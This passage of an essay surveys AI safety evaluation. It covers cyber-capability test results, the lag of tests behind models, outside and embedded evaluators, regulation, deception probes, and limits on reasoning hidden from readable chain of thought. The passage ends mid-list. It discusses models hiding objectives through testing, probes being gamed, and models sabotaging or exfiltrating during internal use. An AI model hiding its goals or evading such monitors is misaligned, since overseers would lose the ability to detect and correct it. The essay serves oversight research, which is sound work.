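AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, if not faster. If the warning task takes an hour and the dangerous one takes 16, the developer has four doublings, or 32 months, of warning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found a doubling time of four months on its own tasks. At that rate the developer has 16 months, or eight months if the danger starts at four-hour tasks. The developer then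 has to subtract the time between tests and the time it takes to build safeguards. These estimates also assume that the trend stays steady and that models master tasks in the order humans would expect.

Models don't always do better on challenges rated easier than on those rated harder. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, gives results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on Hard than on Medium, with 17% against 15%. The differences may be partly chance, but a tester who put off worrying about the Hard challenges until models could solve the Medium ones would have started too late.

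### How quickly models outgrow the tests

The record is easiest to follow in hacking. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level security exercises that AISI uses. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

Those exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human professional about 20 hours. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

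*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. By August, Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 were close to completing all of The Last Ones, according to AISI figures cited in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Those figures seem to be averages.

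These ranges were fairly easy targets. The model started with access to the network, and AISI notes that the ranges had no active defenders, defensive software or penalties for setting off alerts. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems.

So AISI built a harder range. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a company network with no intentionally planted way in, whereas the earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor,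 GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with Astra, or how it would fare against an alert security team. The jump between neighbouring models matters more here. If AISI had finished the range earlier and tested only Sol, it would have seen every attempt fail, even though the next generation succeeded every time. The choice of test matters too, since Astra had not solved any of the challenges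 in Elite, the top category in Irregular's tests.

Even so, people had anticipated this danger. OpenAI had been tracking hacking for years, models completed the easier ranges before the harder one, and OpenAI issued its warning in August, before releasing Astra. The Critical level that OpenAI could not rule out includes models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The warning came late, though, and AISI published its hardest test of Astra about three months after OpenAI released the model.

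Cryptography offers a better example of something experts had not foreseen. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. A test built from the attacks the reviewers knew could not have included this one. The example is limited because someone did think to ask the model to look, and a human worked with it. But it was the same model, at least in name, that AISI had judged in April to be a threat to weakly defended networks.

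Replacing outgrown tests is expensive. A test on which every model succeeds still gives a lower bound on the models' abilities, but no longer even a rough upper bound. By February 2026, models had nearly saturated METR's newly expanded set of tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that the method would need still longer tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that measuring how long people take on 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two specialists per task, would require 3,200 hours of paid specialist work. That could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

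METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgement, and models do worse on those than on coding. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Where models still fail, people often struggle to define success.

### When the successor is already at work

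Tests can also come too late. A developer can use a new model in its own research while testers are still measuring what the model can do, and the public may not know the model exists.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing before release suits products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer. A powerful model can do harm before release if someone steals its weights, an employee misuses it, or the model sabotages research or tries to copy itself outside the company during internal use. METR still considers testing before release necessary, but it also wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, at a minimum, and to try to forecast abilities before training.

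Outside testers often see an early version of a model and publish much later. METR (2026) made its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 from an early snapshot on September 23 and published them on November 9. It judged the snapshot substantially more capable than Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. The finished model may have been more capable still.

OpenAI addressed part of this problem for Astra by running an alignment evaluation that could block internal use and by monitoring the model's full working record, including its chains of thought. But a test before internal use still comes after at least some training, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that training a powerful misaligned model could itself lead to a loss of control. A developer can manage the misuse risk from a sudden new ability if it finds the ability before release and keeps the weights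 secure. If the model might act on its own, the developer has to find the ability earlier, possibly before there is a finished model to test.

### Margins, retesting and tests written by AI

Developers could address much of this by acting while a model is still well below the dangerous level, since they would then not need to know that level exactly. OpenAI already uses such margins, and its decision to treat Astra as possibly Critical before the evidence was complete shows that they can work.

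A margin has to be at least as wide as the next jump, though. On Zero Energy, one generation took the success rate from zero to 100%, and it is hard to say what margin on Sol's score would have covered that. Wider margins would cover more but would also restrict many harmless models. Barnett and Thiergart recommend them anyway, in the form of conservative red lines that outsiders can verify, and warn that a company under commercial pressure may explain away an alarm. A margin can allow for error in measuring how good a model is at hacking, but it can't cover a danger that no test measures.

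Frequent retesting helps when a model's capabilities might jump between two scheduled tests. It also helps with under-elicitation, because testers can try new scaffolds on old models. Rerunning an existing test is cheap. The Decoder puts the cost of a long run on one of AISI's older ranges at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model. The bottleneck is writing new tests. Zero Energy took five months of expert work, and GPT-6.2 Astra did not fail a single run. If AI also speeds up AI research, models will improve more in each month that testers spend writing tests than in the month before. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might already be doubling the pace of research at Anthropic.

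Developers could try to keep up by having AI write the tests. Automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red already search for failures, but inventing a good evaluation is a different job from attacking within one. When METR had models design new evaluations, its researchers considered none of them useful. That may well change, given how quickly models have improved elsewhere. A harder problem would remain, because an AI test writer is either less capable than the model under test, and so may miss things as people do, or just as capable, in which case the developer needs some reason to trust it.

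### Forecasts from smooth trends

If abilities grew smoothly, testers could forecast a successor's abilities before it exists. The most discussed basis for such a forecast is pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use this loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

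In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had held out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have expected about seven weeks of progress at the new rate to take a year.

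The break in the trend may have explanations other than a sudden speed-up in research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and got the benefit of the delayed work all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a worry that the break is a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that its sample is small, and not all the models split text into pieces in the same way, which can affect the score. If gw is right, people inside OpenAI could have seen the break coming, but anyone who had only the trend could not.

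Two capability indices, ECI and MCI, stayed on trend while the loss did not, according to a METR note described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use the extra text they can produce while working on a problem. The steadier indices offer forecasters only limited reassurance, because Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures by April, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

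Loss also misses a great deal because it leaves out the later stage of training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. By Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so anyone who watched only the loss would have missed nearly all the progress in that time.

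Even if testers find a measure that changes smoothly, a particular dangerous ability can still appear abruptly. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps, the same number as The Last Ones, and the model has to get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the attack in 3% of attempts (0.9³² ≈ 0.034). At 99% per step, it completes the attack in 72% of attempts, so a modest, steady gain in reliability makes a rare event likely. A forecaster who measured each step could predict this, but only after working out what the steps are, and a general index doesn't identify them. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

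Trends may be more useful for deciding when to stop and test. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for each company to accept limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. The proposal does not require predictions of specific abilities, but Lorica notes that it would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

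### Testers who are weaker than the model

A tester who keeps up with the frontier may still be less capable than the model under test. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much this matters. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger model that tries to get past it, and used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Under that system, the weaker player's chance of winning is

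1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*gap*/400)),

which is 24% at a gap of 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800. General ability does not translate directly into skill at a particular game, so the researchers estimated the relationship for each of four. They also studied a ladder of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next.

At a gap of 400 points in general ability, this kind of oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, where models argue for opposing answers before a judge. It succeeded 13.5% of the time in Mafia, a game of hidden identities, 10.0% in a game about finding back doors in code, and 9.4% in a game called Wargames. The rates fell further for stronger models.

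These results come from games, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to safety testing. Testers have an advantage over players because they control the model's surroundings and can run it thousands of times, but they are also at a disadvantage because they usually write the test before they have seen the model. The results vary widely between games, which suggests that much depends on whether the weaker party can check the stronger one's work. Checking is often easier than doing, which helps a tester confirm that an attack worked but doesn't help with an attack that the model never showed.

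### How much of the argument survives

The evidence does not show that tests can never set an upper limit on what a model can do. Testers who have an unrestricted model and can fine-tune it can reasonably expect to find more of its abilities than amateur attackers would, at least as long as the weights stay secret. In hacking, weaker abilities appeared before stronger ones, and OpenAI noticed.

A clean result still supports a narrower claim, about one model, a list of known dangers and the elicitation methods of its day. To extend it to a successor, a developer has to assume that the successor's dangerous abilities will grow out of ones the tests already measure, and by less than the safety margin. On Zero Energy, the jump was about as large as a test can show, and with HAWK the model found something that two years of expert review had missed. The assumption will sometimes hold anyway, but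 nobody can yet predict when. It is weakest for a model that might act on its own, because testers then have to outdo the model as well as its users.

This narrower claim fits Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion that evaluations can mark the latest point at which a developer must act, but that waiting until then may already be dangerous.

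## What outside testers and evidence from inside the model add

Critics of developers' testing often treat two complaints as one. The first is that developers assess their own work and gain from a pass. The second is that behavioural tests show only behaviour, whoever runs them. Outside testers can do a lot about the conflict of interest, but their behavioural tests have the same limits.

### What a developer can leave out

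A developer can make a model look safer than it is, without falsifying anything, by choosing which version to report on. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) distinguishes tests of a model that refuses nothing from tests of the same model after the developer has added safeguards, such as filters and training to refuse. The first tests estimate the harm if someone steals the weights or gets around the safeguards, and the second show how well the safeguards hold against the attacks that testers tried.

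When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the companies in early 2025, only OpenAI had given detailed results both with and without safeguards, for its model o1. Anthropic reported on "low-refusal" versions of its models without saying how often those versions refused, and gave no results with safeguards. Google reported only on the safeguarded Gemini 1.5, although customers of its cloud service could fine-tune the model on any data they liked and so remove the safeguards. Meta summarized its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, and DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety tests.

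Bowen and colleagues then compared four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were harmless enough that the models rarely refused. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

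| Model | Correct answers | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge scores, and o1 and Gemini had similar refusal rates, so both measures are needed to tell the three models apart. A stolen o1 would be more useful to a poisoner than a stolen Gemini, which refusal rates alone would not show. With 39 requests, small differences in compliance mean little, but the gap between 50% and 15% is too large to attribute to chance.

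The verdict also depends on who sets the limits. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the work, uses illustrative limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. GPT-4o exceeds both. The strong refusals of o1 might justify releasing it through an interface that OpenAI controls, and the other two models might be safe even with their weights public. If the knowledge limit were 80% instead, all four models would be within it.

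OpenAI's documents for Astra cover both kinds of test, so reporting has improved in places. But developers also use models internally, where the safeguards may be off. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a briefing by Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, who suspected that the tests companies publish had not been representative of how they actually used the models. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that important safeguards were off when their models broke into other companies' systems during testing this summer. A refusal rate measured on the public product is close to irrelevant for a model running without those safeguards.

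### Outsiders without time, access or money

Outside testers have less reason to choose the flattering version, but they may not be given the choice. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they now had days with a model before its release, down from weeks. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, testers often share one connection to the model, with usage caps that prevent large or thorough evaluations in the time available.

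Hard tests are expensive too. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to build a tougher version of a popular hacking benchmark, using serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing so responsibly would mean buying the flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed most of these shortages to companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. Outside testers therefore still have a conflict of interest, because wanting access to the next model gives them a reason to go easy on this one. A tester who gets only four days with a model may also find nothing simply for lack of time.

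### Testers inside the companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, in an early pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture on narrower terms.

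The METR team has six members, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Under the publication terms quoted in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

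This is a real change from the older terms for METR's reviews, which still applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, although it redacted nothing.

OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two interpretability organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

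An embedded team can, in principle, see the failed runs and discarded versions that a final score leaves out, and it can disagree with its host. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, a judgement Anthropic would have had little reason to volunteer.

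METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion report published the same day, shows the limits of the arrangement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

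Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this report, the company could remove any non-public information, a much broader right than it had announced three weeks earlier, when it listed only narrow categories. It said it wanted to withhold material that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions mattered and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers at least know that they have to trust METR about evidence they can't see.

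On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give a British House of Commons committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a company can share a document with a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11.

Some critics think no arrangement of this kind can work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties might have to turn down an audit.

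The October terms partly address this, because METR can now publish over Anthropic's objections. But METR still lacks the authority of bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can order a bank to do things. METR can only publish, and Anthropic invited it in. Publication may be enough to expose selective reporting, but it does little to stop a company that has decided to release a model anyway.

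Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute about the risk of losing control of AI, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Accountants, by contrast, can check a company's books against agreed rules.

### What the rules require

As of December 2026, the law mainly requires developers to produce documents. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the trade publication The Paypers. New York's act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.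 Under both laws, the developer largely decides what evidence to base its framework on, and in practice that is mostly evidence of how its models behave.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit can establish whether a company did what it said it would. If the company said it would run behavioural tests, an audit can confirm that it ran them, but the tests still only provide evidence about the model's behaviour.

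The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring test results. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing. Bowen and colleagues note that another article lets the authorities test a model themselves, with access to source code where necessary. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since August 2026. Article 55 and SB 53 also cover cybersecurity, which depends partly on how systems are built but mainly on how well a company protects its models from theft.

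The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary. According to Anthropic, its signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31. Those standards could require companies to show how they confine their models, which would provide evidence of how the systems are built, but the standards don't exist yet. None of the five requires a developer to show, before releasing a model, that the way the system is built prevents it from doing harm.

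### The same record from two different models

Access limits what an auditor can learn, even one who is independent, well paid and under no time pressure. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses a scale of access proposed by Casper and colleagues in 2024. At the lowest level, a tester sends the model prompts and reads its responses. A tester with access to documents can also read about how the company trained and tested the model. Grey-box access gives limited access to the model's internals, such as through a fine-tuning interface. With white-box access, the tester has the weights and can read or change any number the model computes while producing an answer.

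Outside testers have mostly worked near the bottom of this scale. METR's new position gives it far more documents and conversations, but even the full records of a behavioural test are still behavioural evidence.

Seth and Sankarapu's argument concerns claims that a property is absent, above all that a model has no hidden objective:

1. Governments increasingly want reviewable evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not slip out of control.
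2. The evidence developers supply consists mainly of what the model did in tests and of documents about the company's process.
3. A model that hides an objective throughout testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.
4. The record therefore cannot establish that the objective is absent.
5. Better elicitation and more testers produce more of the same kind of record, so they don't close the gap.

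The third step applies Santos-Grueiro's indistinguishability result to one kind of property and doesn't affect most testing. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a model's behaviour is enough to show that it has an ability, or to measure its bias and its robustness to specified changes. They call a safety claim "fragile" when outsiders can't check it under comparable conditions or its evidence doesn't support it, and they stress that a fragile claim may be true.

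They also compare the access that 21 laws and other instruments presuppose with the access that outside testers routinely get. They judge that SB 53 presupposes access that no independent tester now has at scale, but that better arrangements could close the gap for Article 55. These ratings involve judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments, including SB 53 and Article 55, against the original text.

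Seth and Sankarapu respond to the objection that aviation and medicine manage well enough with tests and safety cases. They say engineers in those fields know fairly well how things fail, and physics or chemistry limits what can happen. Their reply seems right, and it is also a reason to give AI systems similar limits, which studying a model's aims would not provide.

Seth and Sankarapu's conclusion is still stronger than a developer needs. A behavioural record that can't establish that a model has no hidden objective can still make one less likely, if a model hiding an objective would sometimes reveal it. They name evidence that would change their minds, including evaluators routinely catching hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone.

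### Reading a property from a model's activity

If two models behave the same for different reasons, the difference may show up in how they compute their answers. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe turns that list into a single score:

*score* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Here *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the activations, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* are the probe's parameters. To build a probe for deception, researchers collect answers known to be honest or deceptive, record the model's activations for each one, and fit *w* and *b* so that deceptive answers score high. Then they test the probe on answers that were not used to fit it.

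In the best result that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes of this kind distinguished honest answers from strategically deceptive ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones.

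Those numbers are impressive, but their value depends on how the probe is used. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe catches at least 95 of them but raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A developer could still use the alarms to choose which answers to examine more closely. A lack of alarms is more useful as evidence that a model is safe, provided that the catch rate also holds for the kind of deception the developer is worried about.

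Probes have also detected things that outputs did not show. In some reasoning models, a probe detected a sharp drop in the internal signal for refusing a request partway through the reasoning, before the model answered.

Another experiment tested the problem of hidden objectives more directly. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. The teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team that had neither the tools nor access to the training data. This is encouraging, since the successful teams found an objective that someone had deliberately hidden. But because the other team lacked both, the comparison doesn't show how much the tools contributed. People looking for a planted objective also know there may be one to find, and can eventually check their answer.

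### Why a clean probe is not yet proof

A probe finds a pattern that correlates with deception in its training examples, but the pattern may represent something else. The probes for evaluation awareness may have had the same problem. Models also represent more concepts than their activations have numbers, which researchers call superposition, so one direction in the activations can carry several meanings. Sparse autoencoders are a more ambitious technique meant to untangle these concepts, but Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which they did worse than simple probes on practical tasks.

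Researchers can label an answer deceptive only if they know it is, so their examples for probes are mostly of deception that they set up or can check. Nobody has a collection of answers from a frontier model that was successfully hiding an objective of its own. A probe can do very well on staged lies and still miss this kind of deception.

Once a probe counts as evidence, the developer again has an interest in passing. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a company could train a model to have a neat internal signal that satisfies the probe but doesn't drive the model's behavior in real use.

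They propose requiring three kinds of evidence that are hard to fake together. The first is a probe with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on held-out examples. The second comes from activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a model's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes. This tests for a cause, while a probe finds only a correlation. For the third, the developer compares the model before and after safety training to show that the signal arose during that training. An outside tester would reproduce all three in a sealed computing environment, with the thresholds and computing budget fixed in advance, and publish the result even if the attempt failed.

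This would be a clear improvement on taking a company's word, but the pilot starts with an easier claim than the one that motivates it. A developer has to state that the model reliably does something in a given context, and testers must be able to check the claim on held-out examples. Seth and Sankarapu's example is refusing detailed help with making biological weapons, which behavioural tests already measure fairly well. The claim that a model has no hidden objective doesn't fit this form unless someone can say where the objective would show.

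Evidence from inside the model is also harder to get as models grow. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller-scale patching are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For models above about 400 billion, full patching in a secure environment remains an aspiration, as does comparing versions before and after training when that requires the original base model. If the pilot fails, Seth and Sankarapu propose that governments ask developers to support narrower claims.

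Even a probe that worked perfectly would be evidence about only one model, because its weights *w* are fitted to that model's activations. The probe cannot run on a successor with a different number of activations per layer. In a successor of the same size trained from scratch, the same positions in the list of activations will generally mean different things. If the successor is a further-trained version of the old model, the probe may still give plausible scores after the pattern it relied on has shifted. None of the results above come from testing a probe on its model's successor, so they don't show how quickly its accuracy would fall.

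The developer should fit a new probe, but this requires new examples of deception from the new model, which testers have to recognise or provoke. If the new model deceives people in a way its predecessor could not, the examples will omit that kind of deception, and the probe may score just as well on the held-out set.

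## Architectures that limit reasoning outside readable text

Researchers have to fit a new probe to every model because the numbers inside a model have no fixed meaning. Words mostly have fixed meanings, and frontier models work through hard problems in words. A developer could therefore try to design a model whose long reasoning has to pass through text that people can read. If the design guarantees this, the guarantee holds whatever the model learns in training, and it also applies to later models with the same design.

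### Why a transformer has to write things down

Frontier models are mostly transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, a transformer runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the results of the layer below. Through attention, a layer can also use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. Information therefore moves up the stack and forward along the text, but never back down the stack. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model outputs it as a token and processes that token on its next pass.

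Suppose a model can carry out at most 50 steps in one pass when each step depends on the one before. A problem with 5,000 such steps will take it at least 100 passes, and between passes it has to put its progress into tokens. This limit applies only to sequential steps. Within each layer, the model does an enormous number of calculations at the same time, and it doesn't have to write any of them down.

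*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance to read models' reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. It is fragile partly because it depends on the model's design. If engineers add a connection from the last layer back to the first that doesn't go through text, the model no longer has to write out its reasoning.

### The longest path without a readable step

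Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), of Google DeepMind, quantify this argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read.

They don't count layers, because it is unclear what should count as one. Instead, they break the network down into a circuit of simple gates, each of which performs a basic operation on at most two numbers. The depth of a circuit is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to an output. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. Adding *n* numbers has a depth of log₂ *n*, rounded up. The depth of a network *f* is then

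Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of the length of *P*),

where *C* can be any circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as *f*. Without the size limit, a gigantic table listing every possible input and its answer would count as a shallow circuit.

A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a total depth of 9. The first hidden layer contributes 2 (a multiplication and a simple function called a ReLU), the second contributes 4 because it also sums four numbers, and the output contributes 3. If people could read the results of the second hidden layer, the longest unreadable path would be 6.

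In a standard transformer, the readable points are the tokens, so the longest unreadable path runs through a single pass. Other designs allow longer unreadable paths. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, *D* the number of values in each activation vector, and *K* the number of unwritten "thoughts". The formulas omit constant factors.

| Design | Unreadable route | Opaque serial depth grows as |
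|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up through the layers once | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers and along from token to token | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Latent chain of thought | Up through the layers, back to the bottom, and up again | *K* *L* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Unreadable permanent memory | Into the memory and out again, any number of times | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

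With 60 layers, 8,192 values and about a million tokens, the result is 60 × (20 + 13) = 1,980 for the transformer, about 13.6 million for the recurrent network, and about 19.8 million for a model with 10,000 latent thoughts. Doubling the length of the text adds 60 to the transformer's figure and roughly doubles the recurrent network's.

The recurrent formula overestimates the depth of some popular designs. Mamba, for example, normally passes a hidden state from token to token, but a circuit can compute the same result mostly in parallel, so a Mamba model is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

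Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a real network is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on depth, which is what a safety argument needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 for the smallest they examined to 11,662 for the largest. They also published a program that calculates a bound in seconds from the architecture alone, with results about 28% higher than the hand calculations.

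The link between depth and dangerous plans is less certain than the depth calculation itself. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that computers can solve in reasonable time have no shallow circuit of reasonable size. One of them is planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random, so a model should struggle to plan very far within one pass. But these results concern how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so developers can't use them to determine how much scheming a model could do within a depth of 4,490.

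### Settling the matter before training

Limiting a model's reasoning outside readable text requires deciding which points in its computation count as readable. One way is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what they read at a given point, but this is possible only after the model is trained. Another is to consider what training encouraged that part of the model to do. If it learned to imitate human writing, its words should mean roughly what they mean to people.

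Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a November paper from the safety organisation Redwood Research, take the approach based on training and turn it into rules. They count an output as readable if it meets three conditions:

1. The model first learned to produce the output by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
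2. Nobody has since added outputs without a human meaning. This excludes COCONUT, a design from Meta that feeds the model's internal state back in as its next thought, and "abstract" chains of thought made of invented tokens.
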